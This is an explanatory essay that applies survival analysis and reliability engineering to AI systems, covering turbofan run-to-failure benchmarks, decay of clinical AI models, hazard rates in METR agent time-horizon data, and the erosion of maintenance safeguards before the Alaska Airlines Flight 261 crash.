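In 2008, NASA simulated engine failures using C-MAPSS, a program that models a large turbofan engine. *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation* describes how each simulated engine starts with a random amount of wear, then loses flow and efficiency exponentially, at a randomly chosen rate, until it meets a failure criterion. The four main datasets contain 709 engines for training and 707 for testing. The easiest, FD001, has one operating condition and one kind of fault, and the hardest, FD004, has six conditions and two kinds of fault. Training records run to failure, while test records stop earlier, and the task is to predict how many operating cycles each test engine has left.

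Researchers use two error measures, which *FedCMAPSS* (2026) sets out. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, in cycles. The NASA score penalises predictions that are too high more than those that are too low, because an engineer who overestimates an engine's remaining life may service it too late. A prediction d cycles too high adds exp(d/10) − 1 to the score, and one d cycles too low adds exp(d/13) − 1. A prediction 20 cycles too high adds 6.4 points and one 20 cycles too low adds 3.7. A prediction 50 cycles too high adds 147, so one large error can outweigh many good predictions.

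*A Deep Learning-Based Stacking Ensemble Framework for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life* (2026) lists published errors on FD001 and FD003, the sets with a single operating condition. Most are between 11 and 16 cycles, and the lowest is 7.95. Errors are larger on the harder sets. In *Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS* (2026), XGBoost, a common machine-learning method, had an RMSE of 30.38 cycles on FD004. Standardising the sensor readings separately for each operating condition reduced it to 29.08. Combining raw readings with the engine's history under matching conditions gave a slightly lower RMSE of 28.09, though the difference could be due to chance. On FD002, standardising lowered the RMSE but worsened the NASA score, which rose from 12,616 to 13,289.

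Such comparisons can mislead. Many researchers count any engine with more than 125 cycles left as having exactly 125, and *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) does the same. This can lower the reported error because it removes the need to predict the exact remaining life of engines that show hardly any wear. Repeated use of the same test engines is also a problem, which *Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS* acknowledges for its own results.

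The original competition shows how much results can change on a new test set. According to Ramasso and Saxena, the best score was 512 on the first 218 test engines and 5,636 on a final set of 435, or about 2 points per engine compared with 13. The organisers had changed the pattern of remaining lives in the final set to expose methods that fitted the first set too closely.

Even a perfect score would be limited evidence about real engines, because the simulation's designers chose to make damage grow exponentially. A successful program has recovered that known pattern from noisy sensor readings, which doesn't show that real engines follow it.

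### Do deployed AI systems meet the conditions?

The method works on engines because engineers can measure their damage, many similar engines exist, and some have failed under observation. Deployed AI systems only partly meet these conditions.

Performance is the obvious candidate for a damage variable. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in clinical use at a large healthcare organisation and compared their behaviour after deployment with their validation results. None of the four reliably maintained its validation performance. Calibration drifted in a consistent way, often before other changes became detectable. (A system is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 20 percent risk, about 20 percent turn out to have the condition.) Calibration could therefore serve as a measure of damage, much like crack length, but checking it requires knowing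 what happened to the patients.

Other studies have measured decay as a function of time. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) compares a model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month, and the gap between them widens. *Drift Happens* (2026) trains models on data up to many different cutoff dates and plots performance against the time since the cutoff. Averaging over the cutoffs separates the effect of elapsed time from the difficulty of any one period. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) treats reliability as a state that changes over time, much as engineers treat wear.

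All of these quantities measure how well a model performs its ordinary task. A turbine's loss of efficiency is part of the process that ends in failure, whereas a diagnostic model's loss of calibration may harm patients but does not by itself bring an AI system closer to causing a catastrophe. Forecasting a catastrophe this way would require first finding a variable that contributes to one, and then a threshold for that variable.

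Similar units are also hard to find. A company may run thousands of copies of one model, but the copies have the same weights, the numbers learned in training, and therefore the same flaws. They are more like one engine observed thousands of times than a fleet of separate engines. Kopanitsa's four systems had the opposite problem because they worked in separate clinical fields. Performance can also decay unevenly within one system. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method for finding subgroups of people for whom performance has dropped especially far.

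Vela and colleagues found decay in 91 percent of 128 combinations of model and dataset. *High Time for Pathology AI*, which reports the result, warns against taking the 91 percent as the share of medical AI tools that will decay, and describes decay as a risk rather than a certainty.

Which failures a record contains depends on the definition of failure. A hospital can suspend a tool when its accuracy falls to a set level, and a record of these suspensions would be enough to fit a model of ordinary breakdowns. But the record would contain no catastrophic failures, so it could not show how much decay precedes a catastrophe.

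### The case that software does not wear

One might object that none of this is wear, because the model itself does not change. If nobody retrains it, its weights stay the same, and it would do just as well on the old data. The hospital around it has changed. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* lists new scanners, new protocols, different patients and new ways of reconstructing images as causes of decay, all of which lie outside the model. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, write of AI models "aging", but they mean a shift in the data. Their example is a model that misjudges the mood of social media posts after the slang has changed.

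The objection is right about the mechanism, which affects the choice of model. A new scanner arrives on a particular day, so a shock model fits the change better than a model of steady wear. If the hospital brings back the old scanner, performance may recover, which a gamma process rules out. Age is also a poor measure of decay, because two copies installed on the same day can decay at different speeds in different hospitals. Repair can also do more than restore the original condition. Mishra and colleagues class AI systems as "better than new", since developers intend each release to outperform the last. Each release also starts a new record, so most of the histories available to analysts are short.

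The hazard rate of an unchanged model rises if its cases move further from its training data, just as a sound bridge becomes more likely to fail under ever heavier lorries. Measurements can show how far conditions have moved so far, but forecasting the next few years also requires a rate of change. There is no equivalent of Paris's law of crack growth for how often a hospital will replace its scanners or how quickly its patients will change.

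The objection also assumes that the system stays fixed. A system that keeps learning from its users, or that stores notes from one task to the next, changes with use. Errors could build up inside it, which would make the comparison with wear more apt.

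## Whether an AI agent's failure rate rises or falls during a task

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that works through a task in many steps on its own, for example by writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. Its input at each step includes a record of the earlier steps, so an early mistake could make later mistakes more likely. The agent's hazard rate would then rise during the task. There are more data on how the hazard rate changes over time for agents than for any other AI case, and most of those data come from METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley.

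### Time horizons as survival curves

METR rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks on which the agent has a 50% success rate. The paper reports that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

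Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how the measurement works. METR's current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. Engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29 percent of the tasks it had no usable times and took an expert's figure instead. Each AI system then attempts each task, usually several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a falling curve to the results, which one can write as

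S(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵝ].

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the 50% horizon, and the slope β sets how steeply success falls around h. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes.

METR's curve looks like a survival curve with task length in place of age, but each part of it comes from different tasks, whereas a survival curve for water mains follows the same mains as they get older. The marking program also records only whether an attempt succeeded, so the data do not show when a failed attempt went wrong.

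### The half-life proposal

Even so, the simplest survival curve fits these data fairly well. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, as in the constant-rate model of the water main, and its 50% horizon is a half-life. Under this model, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

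Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks, all of which must go right. If they fail independently, only the total length of the task matters, whether an hour's work is divided into six pieces or sixty. An agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing Monday's work would then have a 25 percent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. If this is right, it also suggests that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes, since otherwise one failed subtask would not ruin the whole task.

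The proposal makes a prediction that one can check. Under a constant rate, the horizon for a success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. For a success rate of 80 percent that is

ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322.

Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered this ratio of 0.25 close enough to the predicted ratio, given the noise. The predicted ratio of the 99% horizon to the 50% horizon is about 1/70, so an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than two minutes.

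Ord drew exponential curves over METR's charts and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, with one fewer parameter. He did not run a formal comparison, but he called for one.

People did not fit the pattern of a constant failure rate. They completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, so a constant rate implies that they would complete about 6 percent of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 percent. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing their earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the chart combined people of different ability, which could produce this result even if each person failed at a constant rate.

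### The case for a declining rate

The usual next step in survival analysis is the Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change:

S(t) = exp[−(t/s)ᵏ].

The constant s sets the time scale. The hazard rate stays constant during the task if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1.

Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data in January 2026. The results changed Ord's mind, and he accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents' hazard rates are probably not constant. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, because an extra parameter always improves the fit, but k was also significantly below 1 for every model. The values clustered around 0.6 for agents, compared with 0.37 for people.

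Whether k is 1, which means a constant failure rate, or 0.6 makes a large difference for both long and short tasks. An agent with a two-hour 50% horizon would succeed on 6 percent of eight-hour tasks if k is 1, and on 20 percent if k is 0.6. But its 99% horizon would be about 1 minute 44 seconds if k is 1, and only 6 seconds if k is 0.6.

METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon (the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time) about twenty times as long. Ord concluded that nobody knows how short a task must be for agents to be that reliable. He leaned towards the Weibull curve because he found it more plausible before considering the data.

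### Easy tasks and hard tasks

A falling curve of this kind does not require the hazard rate to fall during any task. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy for an agent, which fails on them at a constant rate of 0.1 per human-hour, and half are hard, with a constant rate of 1 per human-hour. The mix is the same at every task length. (The numbers are invented.)

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent hazard rate per hour |
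|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 37% | 64% | 0.36 |
| 2 hours | 82% | 14% | 48% | 0.23 |
| 4 hours | 67% | 2% | 34% | 0.12 |
| 8 hours | 45% | 0.03% | 22% | 0.10 |

An analyst who sees only the combined results for all tasks would calculate the hazard rate in the last column, which falls from 0.55, the average of the two rates, to 0.10. When tasks are short, the agent succeeds at many of both kinds, so it loses successes on both as tasks get longer. At eight hours, practically all the remaining successes are on easy tasks, so the combined rate is almost the same as the rate for easy tasks. A Weibull curve drawn through the one-hour and eight-hour results has a k of 0.57, close to the value that convinced Ord, although the agent never becomes more reliable during a task.

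This is another example of frailty, but here the unobserved differences are between the tasks rather than between the systems that fail. Ord had raised the possibility in a footnote to his original proposal.

In the November preprint *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) worked out how much the problem limits what anyone can learn from a time-horizon curve. If the slope β is at most 1, METR's curve is identical to some mixture of constant-rate curves. Zhao also considered a wider family of models, in which every task has the same Weibull-shaped hazard multiplied by its own factor. A hazard with exponent k can produce METR's curve if and only if k is at least β. With a slope of 0.8, for example, the rate within each task could fall slightly (k = 0.8), stay constant (k = 1) or rise (k = 2) and produce the same curve, so more data of this kind would not distinguish these cases. Likewise,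 a Weibull fit with an exponent of 0.6 establishes only that k is at least 0.6 within tasks.

In this family of models, a slope above 1 would imply a rising failure rate. The slope is exactly 1 when the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon is 15 minutes and its 50% horizon is 59 minutes, so its slope is almost exactly 1.

METR's tasks seem to differ in ways that the time humans need for them doesn't capture. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks is for AI from which systems solved it. Difficulty rises with human time overall, but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. They conclude that moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The longer tasks in this range may simply be no harder for AI than the shorter ones. If the curve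 instead showed how often agents fail as they work, it would mean that they hardly ever fail between the second minute and the thirtieth, which seems unlikely.

### Running the same task twice

Most agents in METR's data attempted the same task several times, which shows how consistent their results are on a given task. The averaged curve leaves this out. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its attempts at one-hour tasks. If each attempt has an independent 50 percent chance of success, two attempts at the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If instead the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, both attempts will succeed half of the time. In METR's data, 83 percent of the sets of repeated attempts by one agent at one task had all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that this figure would have been about 60 percent if the time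 a task takes humans were the only thing that made attempts alike.

Zhao uses these repeats to estimate k. To succeed at a task twice, an agent must survive twice the cumulative hazard of one attempt. If the failure rate is constant, a single attempt at a task twice as long carries the same cumulative hazard. The agent in the table succeeds twice in a row on 82 percent of easy one-hour tasks and 14 percent of hard ones, or 48 percent overall, which is also its success rate in single attempts at two-hour tasks. This match holds for any mix of easy and hard tasks.

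Doubling the cumulative hazard takes a task less than twice as long if the hazard rate rises during the task, and more than twice as long if it falls. In Zhao's Weibull model the factor is 2^(1/k), which is 1.41 for k = 2 and 4 for k = 0.5. An analyst can therefore estimate k from the factor separating the curves for one success and for two successes. The direction of the result does not depend on the Weibull form. A factor below 2 means that the average hazard rate since the start of the task increased at some point.

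Zhao applied this to METR's two public sets of results, TH1.0 (170 tasks) and TH1.1 (228 tasks). The sets share 155 tasks, so the newer one is not an independent check on the older one. Zhao calculated a 95 percent interval for 1/k for each model, where values above 1 mean a falling hazard rate and values below 1 mean a rising one. No model's interval was entirely above 1 in any of the main analyses. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a falling rate, which is weaker than evidence against one.

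For the most capable models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, many intervals lay entirely below 1:

| Data included | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of attempts | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | no result | 0 of 6 |

Attempts that METR launched in the same batch may share a technical fault and fail together for reasons unrelated to the task, which would make the hazard rate seem to rise. Using only pairs from different batches avoids this problem, and the estimate of 1/k for GPT-5 in TH1.0 was still 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. At that value, succeeding twice on a task was about as hard for GPT-5 as succeeding once on a task 23 percent longer. Zhao also cites an analysis of the same runs by Merlet Echavarría,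 who found that the 50% horizon for four successes in a row was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for one. A constant hazard rate would have made it four times shorter.

The TH1.1 results are much less convincing. The evidence for a rising rate disappears when Zhao keeps only the tasks that people were timed completing, and also when he keeps only those with estimated times. Zhao has not established whether this is because using fewer tasks tends to widen the intervals, because the human times contain errors, or because the mix of tasks is different. The slopes are also unstable. For o3 and GPT-5, the slope was slightly above 1 in TH1.0, which by itself would suggest a rising rate, but below 1 in TH1.1.

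Nobody can verify the method's assumptions from METR's data. The mix of easy and hard tasks has to be the same at every length, as it is in the invented example. Attempts at the same task must be independent once the task's difficulty is accounted for, and the test for shared faults was weak. However, the remaining correlation between attempts would have to be at least 0.26 to cancel the result for a top model in TH1.1, and at least 0.57 in TH1.0. The number of attempts at a task must also not depend on its difficulty in certain ways. In one of Zhao's calculations, where the true value of 1/k was 1, the estimate rose to 1.14 when tasks the agent was likely to fail got more attempts, and to 1.73 when tasks it was likely to pass got more.

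The estimate also depends on the log-logistic curve being the right shape. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes casts some doubt on that, and their more flexible curves predicted results on unseen tasks better. But much of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the doubt applies less to the top models.

Even if all these assumptions hold, a k above 1 has two possible explanations. Mistakes may compound as an agent works, or a task that takes people twice as long may be more than twice as difficult for an agent from the outset, with no change during the task. The first explanation assumes that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer task, but METR never tests the same task at two lengths. Zhao proposes doing this through repeated attempts at tasks that continue one another, with errors inserted on purpose.

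The two-group example makes the principle behind the repeated runs easy to verify. The estimates come from a recent single-author preprint. Its author discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, and says he has checked the results. The estimates considerably weaken the case that the failure rate falls during a task, but they depend too much on the choice of data to establish that it rises.

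### Watching the steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had already run an experiment of roughly the kind Zhao asks for. They gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The instructions supplied all the knowledge and planning the model needed. Every turn has the same form, so a long task differs from a short one only in its number of turns.

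A model that had a constant accuracy p at each turn and could not correct itself would have a 50 percent chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) turns without a mistake. This is Ord's half-life measured in turns. It is about 69 turns at 99 percent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 percent, so a small gain in accuracy can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete.

The models became less accurate as the task went on. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without an error. If its accuracy had been constant, it would have had to be about 95 percent or lower to produce that result. Sinha and colleagues also found a decline when they measured accuracy turn by turn, counting a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

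The decline could come from the growing length of the input or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell below its starting level even with an error-free history, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. It fell further as they inserted more errors. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also did worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue a record full of errors with more errors.

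Self-conditioning cannot make the first mistake come sooner, because the model's history contains no mistakes until then. If one mistake is enough to fail a task, only the length of the input can make the hazard rate rise in this experiment. Self-conditioning matters for tasks that tolerate a few mistakes but fail after too many. On such a task, an agent makes further mistakes at a higher rate once its history contains some, but it can also return to a lower rate. When Sinha and colleagues let a model see only its most recent turns, it kept going for longer, although this works only if the task does not depend on older information.

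Prompting a model to write out its reasoning before each answer did not remove the effect, but the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. In "thinking" mode, these models' accuracy stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have made them less likely to continue the pattern, or removing their earlier reasoning from the record may have helped. Thinking also let models do more in a single turn. In a separate test, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80 percent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Compounding errors may therefore be a weakness of particular models and ways of running them, and the models tested date from 2025.

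Adding numbers is also very different from most work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three more realistic benchmarks and judged that errors had led to further errors in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA, 33 percent on WebShop and 48 percent on ALFWorld. They acknowledge that it is a matter of judgement whether a step in such tasks is correct.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, recorded the step at which each failure happened, so they could draw true survival curves. They adapted the marshmallow test from child psychology. At each of 20 steps, an agent could wait or eat one marshmallow, which ended the run. An agent that waited to the end received two. Eating early counted as failure. They ran the test 84,540 times with eight models and varied the conditions, such as by telling the agent to act as a child or an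 elderly person.

About 6.2 percent of the agents ate at the first step. By the end 17.6 percent had eaten, an average increase of about 0.7 percentage points per step after the first. The pooled hazard rate therefore started high and dropped sharply, but the models differed. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly flat rate, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 failed mostly at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second period of high risk late in the run.

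Frailty also complicates these curves. The odds of eating at any given step were 8.65 times as high for an agent playing a child as for one playing an adult, and each model's curve combines all the roles. Agents in the roles most likely to eat drop out early, so the hazard rate would fall even if each agent's own rate stayed constant. A late rise is harder to explain this way, because the combined rate of agents with constant rates can only fall, so Llama and Devstral may really have become less reliable as the run went on. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the experiment as a controlled stress test and do not claim that it represents agents in real use.

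### Task length and calendar time

None of these experiments measures calendar time. Ord's hazard rate is per minute a human would need for the task, and METR's method doesn't count how long the agent takes. An agent might do eight hours of human work in a few minutes, or thousands of copies might work at once. Using the rate in a survival curve for a catastrophe by 2050 would therefore also require knowing how much work agents do each year and how often their failures cause serious harm.

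A failed attempt in METR's tests harms nobody, but outside the tests the effect of a failure depends on the task. An agent that breaks down halfway through running a power grid may cause a disaster, while a breakdown halfway through an attack on the grid may prevent one. A hazard rate that fell during long tasks would therefore reduce the risk in the first case and increase it in the second.

METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship between human time and difficulty stays the same for longer tasks, so the curve gives little guidance about projects that take months, even in ordinary software work.

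## How safeguards are lost before an accident

A model of wear follows one part, such as a girder or a water main, and usually treats its maintenance as fixed. In practice, people change how often they inspect and repair it. Accident analysts call a safeguard a "barrier" if it must fail or be absent for an accident to proceed. Barriers can weaken for years before anything breaks, through changes that may each look reasonable at the time. The crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 is an unusually well documented example.

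### The jackscrew of Flight 261

On 31 January 2000, an MD-83 airliner dived into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The failed part was in the tail. A long screw, the jackscrew, turns inside a bronze nut to tilt the horizontal stabiliser, the small rear wing that points the aircraft's nose up or down. The nut's threads wear down and have no backup if they fail. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003) describes two safeguards against this failure. Mechanics greased the screw and nut to slow the wear, and less often they measured the play between the threads so they could replace a worn nut in time.

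Alaska Airlines lengthened both intervals in steps. All figures are in flight hours, and a dash means the report lists no change for that year.

| Year | Greasing interval | Wear check interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 500 | – |
| 1988 | 1,000 | about 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | – |
| 1994 | 1,600 | – |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | about 9,550 |
| 2000, after the crash | 650 | 2,000 |

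Some of this happened without anyone choosing it. The threads wear with use, but from 1988 the airline scheduled the wear check by the calendar, first every 26 months and then every 30. That is only 15 percent longer, but the aircraft were also flying more hours each month, so the interval in flight hours grew by about half.

To justify checking for wear less often, the airline reviewed the maintenance records of five aircraft in 1996, but it did not consider the wear check separately. To justify greasing less often, it cited the manufacturer's recommended interval, which had just risen from between 600 and 900 hours to 3,600. The people who set the new interval had not considered the old one or consulted the manufacturer's design engineers. The NTSB observed that the airline and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had apparently taken the lack of recorded trouble as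 sufficient reason to check less often. This was a mistake, because a lack of recorded trouble does not show that less frequent checks are safe.

In September 1997, mechanics in Oakland measured 0.040 inches of play in the aircraft that later crashed, the maximum allowed. The day shift wrote an instruction to replace the nut, but the airline had no spare in stock. Three days later, the lead mechanic of another shift crossed out the instruction, because the reading was within the limit, and ordered the play measured again. Five measurements in a row gave 0.033 inches, and the aircraft went back into service.

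Even 0.033 inches of play was too much, because the nut would not be checked again for 9,550 hours. At the wear rate its designers expected, 0.001 inches per 1,000 hours, the play would have reached about 0.043 inches by then, which was over the limit. The procedure missed this because it compared only the current reading with the limit.

In fact the nut wore much faster. Investigators found no effective grease on the working part of the screw, and the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83* adds that dry residue had plugged the passage that carries grease to the threads. In laboratory tests, ungreased metal wore roughly ten times as fast as greased metal. The mechanic responsible for the last greasing thought the job took about an hour, while the manufacturer allowed more than four. The aircraft crashed nearly 9,000 flight hours after the Oakland measurements, before its next wear check, which was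 due in March 2000. The NTSB blamed the wear on insufficient lubrication and listed the two longer intervals and the FAA's approval of them as contributing causes.

### Why barriers erode

The British sociologist Barry Turner had described histories of this kind in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), which drew on official accident inquiries. He argued that disasters have an incubation period, during which facts that contradict people's beliefs about a system accumulate unnoticed or misunderstood. If so, investigators should usually find that somebody had such a fact beforehand, as the day shift in Oakland did. His idea would be of little use for prediction if organisations that never have a disaster overlook just as many of these facts, and inquiries into disasters cannot show whether they do.

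The psychologist James Reason concentrated on the barriers. In *Human Error* (1990) and later work, he distinguished the mistakes of people at the front line from latent conditions, weaknesses that go unnoticed in a system until another event exposes them. A long greasing interval is a latent condition because it does little harm until a mechanic does the job badly. Reason compared layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes open, close and move. An accident happens when the holes line up. This implies that removing latent conditions should prevent more accidents than retraining whoever made the last mistake. Researchers could test this by comparing similar organisations. The image is hard to refute, since anyone who looks closely at an organisation will find holes, and it does not explain why they should line up.

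In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed that organisations move towards the boundary of safe operation because managers look for savings and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs. If so, safety margins should shrink more often than they grow, at least where competition is strong and nothing counteracts these pressures. Alaska's records fit this prediction, since six of the seven changes to the two intervals before the crash lengthened them. But investigators examined this airline because it had a crash, so a fair test would also count the changes at airlines without one.

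The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people come to accept a smaller safety margin. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she found that engineers had repeatedly seen damage to the space shuttle's booster seals before the 1986 accident. Each time, they analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and came to treat such damage as normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance and stressed that the engineers were following the rules. Her theory predicts that the accepted limit will move after each success, even if nobody has learned more about where failure begins.

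The jackscrew shows how hard it can be to recognise normalisation. Its designers expected 0.0265 inches of play after 30,000 hours. When nuts in service wore faster than that in the 1960s, the manufacturer set the limit at 0.040 inches. But it also tested whether this much play was safe, and changed how it made the screws to reduce wear. An outsider who saw only the higher limit could not tell whether engineers had learned something or become used to a problem. If new tests supported every such change, Vaughan's explanation would not apply.

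Charles Perrow, another sociologist, doubted that good management could prevent every accident. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems are so complex that their parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and so tightly coupled that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. In such systems, he thought, small failures will occasionally combine into a disaster, and extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding complexity. If Perrow is right, accidents should depend more on the type of system than on who runs it. Critics point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where well-run organisations have operated complex systems with few serious accidents. Flight 261 does not support his argument, because a single part failed from a kind of wear its makers knew about.

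Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which explains accidents as failures of control instead of chains of failures. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) explains that a system is safe while it stays within bounds called safety constraints. An accident happens when its controllers fail to keep it there. A controller may be a person, a machine or an organisation. It acts on a process, receives feedback and relies on a model of how the process behaves, and that model can become outdated.

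The jackscrew's threads must always be able to carry their load. The airline enforced this constraint through its maintenance schedule, and the FAA supervised the airline. But both had little feedback about the threads, because mechanics measured them only once every 30 months.

Leveson's approach predicts that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, because controllers may act too late or on a mistaken view of the system. Its weakness is that anyone can describe an accident as a loss of control after it happens. A stronger test is whether System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis built on STAMP, finds dangers in advance that other methods miss.

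### Four barriers in numbers

These theories describe how barriers weaken, but they don't give the probability of an accident. Suppose a system has four barriers, and each fails 10 percent of the time when something goes wrong. If the failures are independent, the probability that all four fail is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

Common-cause failure, in which several barriers fail for one shared reason, can make that figure far too low. Nuclear engineers developed the beta-factor method in the 1970s to allow for it. The analyst splits each barrier's failure probability Q into a part that affects that barrier alone and a part that disables all of them at once. With β for the shared fraction,

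P(all four fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]⁴.

If Q is 10 percent and β is 0.1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is about 0.00007. The total is roughly 1 in 100, a hundred times what it would be if the barriers failed independently, even though each barrier is equally reliable in both cases. A fifth barrier of the same kind would hardly help, because it would reduce only the second term.

Suppose the barriers decay, so that each one's chance of failure rises by 5 percentage points a year, from 10 percent at the start to 30 percent after four years.

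| Years since start | Each barrier fails | All four fail, independent | All four fail, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.16% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 30% | 0.81% | 3.5% |

If the four barriers are independent, tripling each one's failure probability multiplies the probability that all four fail by 3⁴, or 81. With the shared cause, that joint probability is higher throughout but rises only about three and a half times. Decay therefore causes the largest proportional increase in risk in systems with independent barriers, which also look safest at first.

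If something goes wrong once a year from the start through year 4, there is about a 1.4 percent chance that at least one of the five problems gets past all the independent barriers. An analyst who assumed that the barriers stayed as good as new would calculate 0.05 percent. The error is largest late in the period, as it was for the water mains.

Flight 261 illustrates both effects. Mechanics were scheduled to grease the aircraft's jackscrew three times after the 1997 wear check. At the 1987 interval of 500 hours, they would have greased it about 18 times over the same flying time. If each greasing had an independent 10 percent chance of being inadequate, the chance of three bad ones in a row would be 1 in 1,000, and 18 in a row would be practically impossible. But a plugged grease passage that nobody cleared could have made every greasing inadequate. The same person could also make the same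 mistake each time. Two other Alaska jackscrews had worn unusually fast, and the mechanic who last greased the crashed aircraft's jackscrew had also greased one of them.

The beta-factor method is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables either every barrier or only one. More elaborate versions allow two or three to fail together, but they need more data. Analysts usually estimate β from records of similar equipment, but no comparable records exist for the safeguards around advanced AI systems. A model that checks another copy's work may well miss the same errors. Touzet and colleagues note that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies between events.

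### Adding a clock

After October 1997, no wear check failed on the Flight 261 aircraft, because none was due before the crash. A simple fault tree might put "greasing fails" and "wear check fails" under an AND gate, but this would not represent a check that would have worked and was due a few weeks after the crash.

Dynamic probabilistic risk assessment combines an event tree with a simulation of the system over time. The simulation runs until something uncertain happens, such as a repair or an operator's decision. It then splits into branches, each with a probability, and each branch continues from its own physical state. This produces a set of dated histories. The survival curve is the total probability, at each date, of the histories that have not yet ended in failure. The histories also show how long each warning lasted.

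As a simplified example, suppose the jackscrew has 0.040 inches of play at a wear check and its threads fail when the play reaches 0.115 inches. It wears by 0.001 inches per 1,000 hours after a good greasing and by 0.010 inches after a bad one. Mechanics grease it at the check and every 2,550 hours afterwards, and each greasing has a 10 percent chance of being bad. The wear rates roughly follow the NTSB's figures, but the other figures are invented, and real wear changes once the threads become very thin.

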